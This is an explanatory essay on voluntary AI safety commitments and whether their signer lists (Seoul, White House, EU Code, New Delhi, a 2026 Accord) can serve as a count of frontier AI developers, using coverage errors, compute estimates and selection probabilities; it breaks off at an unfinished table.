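# Why AI companies sign voluntary safety commitments, and whether the lists of signers can count frontier developers

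## The main commitments and who signed them

Since 2023, governments have repeatedly asked AI companies to sign public promises about how they will develop AI. Each of these voluntary AI commitments is a published text, usually about testing, securing and reporting on AI models. The host, a government or other public body, draws up or announces the text and gathers the signatures. The signatory list is the published list of organisations that have agreed to the text.

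A company that breaks a voluntary commitment faces no penalty under the commitment itself, though its reputation may suffer and some of what it promised may be legally required in some places. Hosts often do not check whether companies keep their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor the promises companies made to the US government in 2023 or to report the results to the public.

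Officials and journalists often treat a list of signatories as a list of the world's frontier developers, meaning the companies whose own models are at or near the most capable. Hosts encourage this. When Britain and South Korea gathered 16 signatures in 2024, the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) described the signers as "the most significant AI technology companies around the world". If the signers were exactly the frontier developers, counting the names would show how many there are.

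### Five lists

| Commitment | Date | Host | Signers | Core promise | Way of joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | US government under President Biden | 16 (7, then 8 in September 2023, then Apple in July 2024) | Eight promises on testing models before release, securing them and earning public trust | Agreement with the White House, in three rounds |
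| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 21 May 2024 | UK and South Korea | 20 (16, then 4 by February 2025) | Publish a safety framework; hold back a model if its severe risks stay above the company's own limits | Agreement with the hosts, which publish the names |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | 10 July 2025 | European Commission | 21, plus xAI for one chapter (9 September 2026) | Follow set practices on transparency, copyright and, for the most advanced models, safety and security | A signed form, open to any provider of general-purpose models |
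| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | 19 February 2026 | Indian government | At least 11 | Better measurement of AI's use in the economy; AI that works in many languages | Joint announcement at a summit |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | US government under President Trump | 6 | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Signature at a White House meeting |

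The seven companies on the first White House list, in July 2023, made promises about future models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text's examples of that frontier included GPT-4 and Claude 2, then the best models of OpenAI and Anthropic. A company far behind OpenAI could therefore have signed without having or planning any model the promises covered. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signer's own best one, so the promises could apply even to a company whose models were well behind the frontier.

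The second round of signers included Adobe, Salesforce and the data-analysis firm Palantir. Apple followed in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence features. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the promises fit some of these signers poorly. For example, the signers promised to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but several of them largely do not develop models. The Trump administration later revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but the companies' commitments stayed in place.

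The EU's Code of Practice belongs in the table with a reservation, because companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with a binding law, the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security concerns only the small number with the most advanced ones. Signing the whole Code is therefore not evidence that a company has such a model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter, which does not concern most providers. The Commission cautions that new signatures may take a while to appear, so the figure of 21 is right for 9 September 2026 but could be slightly off for any later date.

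Even the number of companies that signed the New Delhi commitments is uncertain. The Asia Group, a consultancy, names 11 but introduces them with "including", so its list may be incomplete, and a count of 13 circulated after the summit. Fortune (2026) classed the commitments as safety commitments. That seems generous, since one promise concerns data on AI's economic use. The Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026) describes the framework as a whole as meant to promote "inclusive, multilingual and privacy-focused AI". The Indian government wanted domestic firms beside the global ones, and four of the 11 companies The Asia Group names are Indian.

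The Accord of September 2026 has the shortest text, at one page, and the shortest list of signers. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that no court could enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". Officials later met the signers to agree on dates for carrying it out. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the same six companies, except that it names SpaceX instead of xAI. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027.

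### What the Seoul text promises

Of the five lists, Seoul's has the widest geographical spread and the word "frontier" in its title, so it is the most likely to be mistaken for a full count of frontier developers. Its signers agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has eight numbered paragraphs under three headings.

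The first five paragraphs deal with risk. A signer will:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable;
- explain how it will keep risks below them;
- lay down what it will do if a model crosses one;
- keep investing in its ability to do all this.

If no safeguard brings the risk below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The sixth paragraph requires staff, resources and clear responsibility inside the company. In the last two, signers promise to publish how they carry out the rest and to explain what part outsiders, such as governments and academics, play in judging the risks.

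This promise is more demanding than most, but it leaves companies a good deal of discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors", and the text contains no figure or example of a risk that would be too high. Signers may change their approach if they say so publicly and give reasons. They may also withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

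The definition of frontier AI matters more for counting frontier developers. The text uses the term only for general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and all its references to models mean those. It does not require a signer to have such a model. A company with less capable models can therefore sign in good faith and commit to publishing a framework before it has any model the framework applies to.

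The list had grown only once by June 2026. The UK government added four companies to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the chipmaker Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also counts sixteen original signers and four later ones in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

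### Who is on the lists

The next table gives every organisation once, beside the commitments it has signed.

| Commitments signed | Organisations |
|---|---|
| All five | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| All except the 2026 Accord | Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft |
| All except the EU Code | Meta |
| White House 2023, Seoul, EU Code | IBM |
| White House 2023, Seoul, 2026 Accord | Nvidia |
| Seoul, EU Code (safety chapter only), 2026 Accord | xAI |
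| White House 2023, Seoul | Inflection AI |
| Seoul, EU Code | Mistral AI |
| White House 2023 only | Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| Seoul only | 01.AI, G42, Magic, MiniMax, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |
| EU Code only | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |
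| New Delhi only | BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI, Soket |

The five lists name 43 organisations in total. Of these, 31 are on only one list and three are on all five. If each list were a fair count of the same group of companies, the lists would overlap far more.

A sixth list, from November 2026, fits the pattern. President Macron of France got ten companies to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, signers agree to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the ten as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not sign, though both had signed the Accord in Washington six weeks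 earlier. Microsoft's chief executive attended the Washington meeting but did not sign the Accord. Only OpenAI and Anthropic are on both lists, and the frontier is unlikely to have changed that much between September and November.

Some signers on the Seoul list are puzzling if it is read as a list of frontier developers. Samsung Electronics is best known for phones and memory chips, and Naver for running South Korea's main search engine. IBM sells software and services to businesses. G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi. All four have built AI models or helped build them, but few people would name them first if asked who makes the most advanced AI.

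Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are missing from the list of signers. DeepSeek released a free model in January 2025 that drew worldwide attention and sent Nvidia's share price down. When Britain extended the list a few weeks later, it added two other Chinese companies. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, is also absent, although MLex reports that it has invested in two signers, MiniMax and Zhipu.ai.

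### Counting from a membership list

Statisticians have terms for what goes wrong here. Suppose someone wants to know how many restaurants a town has, but has only the membership list of the local restaurant association. The population is the whole group to be counted, here every restaurant in the town. A sample is the part of the population that can be examined.

Suppose a town has 50 restaurants and its restaurant association has 40 members. Ten of the members are wholesalers, caterers and a cookery school, which have an interest in restaurants but aren't restaurants themselves. Listing units that don't belong to the population is called overcoverage. The other 30 members are restaurants, so the list omits 20 of the town's 50, which is called undercoverage.

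Counting the members gives 40, but the correct answer is 50. Including wholesalers raises the count and missing restaurants lowers it, so the two errors can cancel out. If ten more wholesalers joined, the list would have the correct total of 50 names, but 20 of them would be wholesalers and 20 restaurants would still be missing. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that a list is accurate.

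The counter also can't easily correct for the missing restaurants. If someone had visited 30 addresses drawn at random from all those in town, the share that were restaurants would give an estimate for the whole town, with a calculable margin of error. The association's members are a self-selected sample. They chose to join, so they may differ systematically from the restaurants that stayed out. For example, the association might hand out a window sticker that tourists trust, so places near the station join, while a suburban noodle bar that is full of regulars every night sees no point in paying the fee. Studying the members more closely would not reveal how many such noodle bars there are.

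As a count of the world's frontier developers, the Seoul list includes too many companies (overcoverage) if the models of Samsung, Naver, IBM or G42 fall short of the frontier, and leaves some out (undercoverage) if those of DeepSeek or Alibaba reach it. The signers are only partly self-selected, because for most of these commitments the host also had to approach or accept the company. Counting frontier developers is harder than counting restaurants. Anyone can check whether a building serves dinner, but people who agree on every fact about Naver's or DeepSeek's models may still disagree about whether the company is at the frontier, because they use different tests.

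## What makes a company a frontier developer: Samsung, Naver, IBM and G42 as test cases

Whether Naver or IBM is a frontier developer depends on the test. Governments, researchers and companies use at least four, and they often don't make clear which one they mean:

- Capability: the company's best model is close to the best model in existence.
- Compute: the company has trained a model with more than a stated amount of computation.
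- Own best: the company's new model is better than any model it made before.
- Intention: the company is trying to build models at the frontier, even if it has none yet.

The capability and own-best tests are easy to confuse because both compare a model with the best so far. Suppose the strongest model in the world scores 60 on an exam, and a company whose best model scored 5 releases one that scores 6. The new model passes the own-best test but falls far short of passing the capability test. If the leader then releases a cheaper model that scores 58, that model passes the capability test because it is close to the best in the world, but it fails the own-best test because the leader already has a model that scores 60.

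A company can pass the intention test without having a model. Outsiders can only infer its intention from what executives announce and what hardware the company buys.

### How close is close?

The capability test needs a measure of models' ability and a margin that counts as close. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, publishes an index that combines nine sets of tasks. Knowledge work, coding, science and general questions each make up a quarter of the score. When the company launched the fifth version of the index on 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57 and its GPT-6.1 Sol had 55, while Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, had 50. If "close" means within five points of the leader, only Anthropic and OpenAI are frontier developers, but a ten-point margin would add Google.

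Using Arena's ranking alone instead would put Meta at the frontier and leave OpenAI out. On the Arena website, people vote between answers without knowing which models wrote them. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site, gives Arena's overall ranking for the last full week of November. Anthropic had six of the top ten models, Google three and Meta one. OpenAI had none, although a month earlier it had two of the top three on the Artificial Analysis index. The Arena ranking is weak evidence that OpenAI isn't a frontier developer, because the votes measure what people prefer rather than what a model can do.

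The frontier also moves quickly. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead on the Artificial Analysis index in November with 65 points. If that score comes from the same version of the index, Gemini 4 Argon fell from 8 points behind the leader to 15 within weeks, even though the model itself had not changed.

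The choice of margin makes little difference for Samsung, Naver, IBM and G42, because none of them has a model among the leaders in either ranking.

### The commitments use different tests

The White House changed its test within two months. Its July 2023 text covered only models beyond the industry frontier, a strict form of the capability test that required a model to beat every released model. Ee and O'Brien noted at the time, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, that the announcement explicitly targeted frontier models. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) named Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan beside GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier, and all four came from companies that were signing.

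Wang and colleagues document that the White House had switched to the own-best test by September. The change made little difference to OpenAI, because its best model was also one of the best in the industry. It mattered a great deal to IBM, which signed in September. IBM's promises about testing new models now applied as soon as it improved on its own best model, whereas under the July wording they would have applied only once IBM had overtaken GPT-4 and every other released model.

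The new wording therefore applied the promises to more models, which was probably good for safety. It also made a signature weaker evidence that a company was at the frontier, because nearly every company that develops models will eventually make one that outperforms its last.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 went back to a capability test but loosened it slightly. A model that only matches the most advanced ones also counts, so several companies can have a frontier model at the same time. The promise to publish a safety framework applies immediately to a signer without a frontier model, but the promises to assess such a model's risks and to hold it back have no effect yet.

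The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that pose "systemic risks", according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is meant for these models.

### Working out training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. It is a useful stand-in for capability because models trained with more of it tend to do better on tests. A company also doesn't need to run any exam to know its figure. For language models, a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

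C = 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model), and D is the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words in the training text). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds four more operations. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, N counts only those.

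The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research institute in Abu Dhabi that signed the Seoul commitments, has published the figures for its Falcon 180B model. Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023), in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, give it 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens. The rule gives:

C = 6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴

The institute's own figure for compute is 43,500 petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the total is about 3.76 × 10²⁴ operations. The two results differ by less than one per cent.

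Training Falcon 180B took about 38% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so the model fails the compute test. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵, more than five times as many, though it labels that estimate imprecise. Yet Almazrouei and colleagues ranked Falcon 180B among the top three language models they knew of, the other two being PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Their claim deserves some caution because they were judging their own model. But if they were even roughly right, a company could have been close to the frontier in 2023 while falling well short of the compute threshold.

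The compute test can also include companies that few people would expect. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. One was Metabrain, from the Saudi oil company Aramco, at an estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵.

Many of the compute figures are uncertain because companies keep the details secret. Epoch AI calculates compute from the number of parameters and tokens, or from the hardware and training time, when it can. Otherwise it often estimates compute from a model's test scores. When it tried that method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below the threshold, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

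A fixed threshold also becomes less selective as companies train larger models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok-3, a 2025 model, or 46 times the EU's threshold. A company that only just reaches 10²⁵ today is passing a threshold that OpenAI passed with GPT-4, released in March 2023. For its own database, Epoch AI uses a relative definition, counting a model as frontier if it was among the top five by training compute when it was released.

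### Naver

Naver signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Its strongest model then was probably HCX-003, a HyperCLOVA X model that it recommended to customers for "sophisticated tasks". In December 2025 it released HyperCLOVA X SEED Think, with 32 billion parameters. Naver designed this model with particular emphasis on reasoning in the Korean language and cultural context, according to *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026). That emphasis may not raise its score on an index made up largely of international coding and science tasks.

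The scores of Naver's HyperCLOVA X SEED Think (32B) show how easily index numbers mislead. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Inference AI Model Listed on Global Benchmark* reported 44 points on the Artificial Analysis index in December 2025. By March 2026, the score in Dataconomy's *HyperCLOVA X SEED Think (32B)* was 23.7. Opper's *HyperCLOVA X SEED Think (32B)*, which also uses Artificial Analysis data, gives 11.4 and attributes it to the previous version of the index. The scores probably fell because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing tasks that have become too easy. None of the three can be compared with Claude Opus 5.5's 58 points on version 5. Opper's ranking, which places the model 263rd out of 526, is easier to interpret.

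Naver may have released something stronger since, but it probably hasn't caught up with the leaders. The newsletter SemiAnalysis called Motif 3, from a start-up with fewer than 30 people, "by far the best Korean model" on the Artificial Analysis index.

The evidence on compute is incomplete. Naver (2025) reported training an earlier model, HyperCLOVA X THINK, on 6 trillion tokens. If the company trained the 32-billion-parameter model on the same amount, the rule gives about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 12% of the EU's threshold. Naver would have needed about 52 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10²⁵ with a model of that size.

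Naver better meets the test of intention. In a Naver announcement, Sung Nako, an executive at its cloud division, spoke of developing "technologies on par with global frontrunners". Naver Cloud claims in an entry on a European Commission website to own supercomputers that can train models with more than 100 billion parameters. That capacity alone wouldn't settle whether Naver meets the compute test. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than Falcon 180B took.

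### IBM

IBM released version 4.2 of its Granite models in August 2026, and the cloud provider Vultr describes the 30-billion-parameter model as the family's flagship. Opper's *Granite 4.2 30B* gives that model 5.5 points on an index whose tasks match version 5. This figure is second-hand, and Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Granite 4.2 30B* showed no score for the model in early November. But the figure is consistent with the 5 points that Artificial Analysis' *Granite 4.2 8B* reports for the smaller model. On that evidence, IBM is more than 50 points behind Claude Opus 5.5, too far to count as close under any reasonable margin.

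This doesn't mean that Claude is ten times as capable, because the index consists mostly of tasks hard enough to distinguish the leading models from one another. Weaker models score close to zero on some of them. According to Opper, Granite 4.2 30B scored 0% on two sets of coding tasks but correctly answered 64% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond.

IBM also appears to compete on price. The smaller Granite model costs $0.06 per million input tokens, while the Arena table lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4, more than 60 times as much. A company that sells small, cheap models to businesses may not want to build the most capable model. IBM's scores measure only the models it has released, and it may be able to build more capable ones.

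Granite 4.2 30B has 30 billion parameters, so IBM would have needed to train it on about 56 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations. That is 16 times as many tokens as TII used for Falcon 180B, so Granite probably fails the compute test.

IBM seems to pass the own-best test. In April 2026, Design for Online's *Granite 4.0 H Small* (2026) listed that model at 10.8 points on the Artificial Analysis index. A few weeks later, Design for Online's *Granite 4.1 30B* (2026) listed its successor at 14.7. If the older model was IBM's best and the index didn't change in between, the new model beat IBM's previous best and the White House promises of September 2023 covered it, even though it ranked 231st out of 368.

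### Samsung and G42

There is much less evidence on Samsung and G42. In 2023, Samsung introduced its own family of models, Gauss, and G42 helped build Jais, a model for Arabic and English. The comparison below lacks the size, compute and index scores of their current models, so only two indirect observations are possible.

Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on version 5 of Artificial Analysis's index, and Google came next with 50 points. Any Samsung or G42 model that Artificial Analysis had tested was therefore at least eight points behind the leader. None of the four companies has a model on Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. This is only moderate evidence that they fail the compute test, because the list dates from mid-2025 and Epoch AI could not confidently rule out 22 other models. Epoch AI also searched most thoroughly for models from seven companies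 it knew had enough hardware, and these four were not among them.

| | Samsung | Naver | IBM | G42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model family at the Seoul signing | Gauss | HyperCLOVA X | Granite | Jais |
| Strongest model identified for late 2026 | No data | HyperCLOVA X SEED Think | Granite 4.2 30B | No data |
| Parameters | No data | 32 billion | 30 billion | No data |
| Training compute | No data | No data | No data | No data |
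| Index version 5 (Claude Opus 5.5: 58) | No data | No data; 11.4 on an earlier version | 5.5 | No data |
| Capability test | No sign of passing | Fails | Fails | No sign of passing |
| Compute test | No sign of passing | Probably fails | Probably fails | No sign of passing |
| Own-best test | No data | Passes by its own account | Probably passes | No data |
| Intention test | No data | Passes by its own account | No data | No data |

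"No data" marks a gap in the comparison, and the company may still have published data. The comparison also lacks the sizes of the models the four companies had when they signed. Naver's pass on the own-best test is based on Sung's claim of "substantial progress" with HyperCLOVA X THINK.

### Do they belong on the list anyway?

A defender of the Seoul list could accept all of this and still want the four companies on it, because a safety framework is most useful if a company writes it before it has a dangerous model. Companies can also advance quickly. SemiAnalysis reports that Motif's first model trained from scratch had only 2.6 billion parameters and came out roughly a year before Motif 3 overtook every other Korean model on the index. A host that waits until a company reaches the frontier may be too late to influence its first frontier model.

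Another reason is that developers aren't the only companies whose decisions affect safety. A phone maker that builds another company's frontier model into its handsets decides who can use it and what safeguards apply. The Seoul text covers frontier "models or systems", so a product built on someone else's model could arguably count as a frontier system. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the text the September signers agreed to, recognised that companies' responsibilities differ by role.

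These are good reasons to invite Samsung, Naver, IBM and G42, and nothing in their scores suggests that they signed under false pretences. But the reasons support a different kind of list from a count of companies with their own frontier models. The Seoul list's 20 names are too many for that count. Motif, which hasn't signed, has at least as good a claim as Naver to be on a list of companies that might reach the frontier. A list of companies that deploy other people's frontier models would need thousands more names.

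Hosts could avoid much of this confusion by recording why each company is on the list. Wang and colleagues recommend that governments tailor commitments to particular companies, or to one layer of the AI supply chain, and state which companies belong to it. Readers could then count the developers separately from the companies that mainly use others' models.

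## Who is asked to sign: the host's part in the selection

Nobody forced Naver or Anthropic to sign the Seoul commitments, but neither company could join the list without the hosts' agreement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, is therefore only half right to call the commitments "voluntary pledges by self-selected participants".

### Two steps to a place on the list

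A company's chance of appearing on a list is the product of two probabilities:

P(listed) = P(asked) × P(signs, if asked)

P(asked) is the probability that the host offers the company a place, regardless of which of them made contact first. P(signs, if asked) is the probability that the company accepts the offer.

Suppose a government is gathering signatures, and two companies, Ash and Birch, would each have an 80% chance of signing if asked. Ash has its headquarters near the ministry, and there is a 90% chance that officials will ask it. Birch is abroad and little known, so its chance of being asked is only 20%.

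Ash: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

Birch: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

Ash is four and a half times as likely to be on the list, and none of the difference comes from the companies' own choices.

Officials are certain to ask Cedar, a famous developer, but Cedar dislikes public promises and accepts only 16% of the time. Its chance of appearing on the list is therefore 16%, the same as Birch's. A reader of the published list can't distinguish Birch's absence from Cedar's, although Cedar can be missing only because it refused. If Birch is missing, the probability that it refused is only 1 in 21, because the chance that officials asked and Birch declined is 4% (0.2 × 0.2), while the total chance that Birch is missing is 84%.

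Any provider of general-purpose models can sign the EU's Code of Practice by sending in the form, so the probability of being asked is effectively 1 for all of them. A company needs the host's agreement to join any of the other four lists.

### Seoul and the wish for geographical spread

The UK government was open about wanting signers from many places. The headline of its announcement named the four regions the companies came from, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, praised the "better representation across the globe" since the previous summit at Bletchley Park.

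Ten of the 16 original signers had their headquarters in North America, nine in the United States and one, Cohere, in Canada. Of the other six, Naver and Samsung are South Korean, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates, Zhipu.ai is Chinese and Mistral AI is French. Mistral was the only European signer, so without it the hosts could not have claimed that the list included Europe.

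Geographical spread is a sensible aim for a diplomatic summit, but it makes the list of signers a poor count of frontier developers. A host that wants a signer from the Middle East will ask the best developer in Abu Dhabi before the twelfth-best in California, even if the Californian company has better models.

Companies also seem more likely to appear on a list when their own government is the host. Naver, Samsung and the four Indian companies that signed in New Delhi each appear on only one of the five lists, the one their own government helped to gather. This effect is harder to see for American companies, because many of them appear on lists whichever country hosts. For example, six of the 11 companies named as New Delhi signers are American.

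However, hosting a summit doesn't guarantee the host country's developers a place on the list. Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, but the only British developer on the list is Google DeepMind, which belongs to an American company. London-based Stability AI signed the White House commitments in 2023 but isn't on the Seoul list. The hosts may not have asked it, or it may have declined.

LG, SK Telecom and Kakao are missing too, although all three are large South Korean companies that develop language models. Companies at that summit could also sign the separate Seoul AI Business Pledge, which offers a way to test the host's influence. If LG signed the pledge but not the safety commitments, it was willing to make public promises about AI in front of its own government. That would make it more likely that the hosts never asked LG to sign the commitments, although LG might have found their text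 too demanding.

The test also needs a comparison of the companies' models as of May 2024. If Kakao's models were as good as Samsung's, the hosts can't have chosen on capability alone. If Kakao's were clearly worse, the hosts may have picked the two strongest Korean developers. Without that comparison and the list of the pledge's signers, the three absences show only that being Korean wasn't enough.

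The UK government published supportive statements from executives or advisers at 13 of the 16 signers, but none from Naver, Samsung or Mistral, the companies whose own explanations for signing matter most.

### How India put its list together

India's electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi commitments at the summit's opening ceremony on 19 February 2026. The news agency report *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (IANS, 2026) names only the four Indian participants (Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket) and calls the rest "global frontier AI firms".

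Vaishnaw distinguished the two groups. ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* quotes him referring to "leading frontier AI companies, along with India's own innovators". On a natural reading, he wasn't claiming that the Indian companies were at the frontier. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, later lost this distinction by describing all the signers as "leading global and Indian frontier model developers". Anyone who counted frontier developers from that description would include four companies that the host had put in a separate category.

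Even the signers' names are hard to establish. Singh and colleagues count 13 signers but name only Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Sarvam. Their count is probably the best available because they cite the summit's official document. If it's right, The Asia Group's (2026) list of 11 is two entries short. That list also includes Anthropic twice, which may be a slip for another signer. ThePrint's news agency report misspells BharatGen and Gnani as "Bharatjan" and "Yani", so a researcher relying on it could add two companies that don't exist.

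Mistral could be one of the missing names. According to Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave a keynote speech at the summit, but that doesn't show that Mistral signed the commitments.

The evidence is better on where the Indian names came from. Nine days before the announcement, the Indian government's press office, PIB, published *Democratising AI in India* (2026), which names 12 developers that the government had chosen for support from more than 500 proposals under the IndiaAI Mission, its national AI programme. All four Indian signers are among the 12, so the government already knew these companies and had judged their plans worth backing.

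State support seems to have mattered more than published test results. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) looked for scores from the 12 supported developers in eight areas of capability. Only Sarvam had published results in several areas. The study found no results for Soket, and the only score Gnani had reported was 38% on a test of whether a model correctly calls outside software, which was not one of the eight areas. Krutrim, an Indian developer outside the 12, had published results in three areas but isn't among the 11 named signers.

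This comparison is limited because a company can have a good model without publishing scores, the study came out six months after the summit, and Krutrim might be one of the two unnamed signers. Still, Soket would have been an odd choice if the Indian government had been looking for its country's most thoroughly tested models.

Support wasn't enough either, because the other eight supported developers aren't among the named signers. Some of them may have been a poor fit for the text. Avataar, for example, is working on video generation, while the signers promised to improve how they test AI across languages and cultures. That promise suits companies that specialise in Indian languages, and it also suited the host. Singh and colleagues write that India wanted to shift the discussion from who was building the most capable language model to putting AI to use. A government with that aim has good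 reason to invite Sarvam and Gnani, however far they are from the frontier.

### The Accord that a signer drafted

In Washington, one of the signers did much of the work that a host usually does. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, draws this account from reports by Semafor and Politico, which relied on unnamed sources.

In late September 2026, Trump held a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sat next to Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, and the idea for an accord came out of their conversation. Zuckerberg then discussed possible principles with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. He circulated a draft before the executives' lunch with Trump on 29 September, and Huang helped win support for it among the guests.

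Politico's sources described Zuckerberg as the chief architect. Two of them said Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text before the lunch, so the White House did more than host. Meta declined to comment to Politico. The outline of the story is fairly credible because Semafor had three sources and Politico five, although some of the same people may have spoken to both.

Zuckerberg had influenced the White House's AI policy before. Semafor reported in May 2026 that he, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks had persuaded the administration to halt an executive order that would have created some oversight of powerful new models. One of Semafor's sources said OpenAI had supported the order. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces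 AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

A signer that writes the text will write one it can accept. Meta's P(signs, if asked) was therefore close to 1 from the start, while other companies had to decide whether they could accept a competitor's draft. The six signers are more strongly self-selected than the signers in Seoul, since at least two of them helped decide what they would sign. But the White House still controlled who was invited.

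The lunch also allows a rough estimate of the probability that a company signs if asked, which is rarely possible for these lists. Hindustan Times names people from ten companies as attending: the six signers, plus Microsoft, Amazon, AMD and Palantir. If all ten were asked to sign, 60% did. The true figure may be lower, because the newspaper mentions other technology leaders without naming them, or higher, because some of the companies at the lunch may not have been asked.

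Nvidia signed the Accord and AMD did not, though both are best known for chips. Nvidia also releases its own AI models, which gives it some claim to be on a list of companies that develop and deploy them, and its chief executive had helped with the draft. AMD's absence may mean only that nobody thought the Accord concerned it.

Microsoft's and Amazon's decisions are harder to explain that way, because both companies develop large models and had signed the White House commitments of 2023. Hindustan Times gives no reason for either decision. Amazon's guest was its founder, Jeff Bezos, who stepped down as chief executive in 2021 and may not have been the right person to commit the company. That wouldn't explain Microsoft's decision, because its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was there. Microsoft was also willing to make some voluntary promises about AI, as it had signed the New Delhi commitments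 in February 2026.

Zuckerberg told reporters that "the whole industry could come to" the Accord. Four weeks later, Crowell & Moring still counted six signers.

Every guest Hindustan Times names was from an American company. The Accord's all-American list is therefore not evidence that foreign developers refused to sign, because the White House may never have offered Mistral or DeepSeek a place.

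### Did the host ask, or did the company offer?

The host-country effect may have a different explanation. Hosts may treat all companies alike, while local companies are keener to sign because they want to please their own government. In that case the signers are self-selected, and the host's invitations explain much less.

A list of signers can't show whether the host asked more local companies or local companies were more likely to accept. Suppose there are 100 local developers and 100 foreign ones, all equally capable. If the host asks 90 local companies and 30 foreign ones, and 60% of each group accept, 54 local and 18 foreign companies sign. The totals are the same if the host asks 60 of each, and 90% of the local companies but only 30% of the foreign ones accept.

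| Case | Companies | Asked | Signed | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
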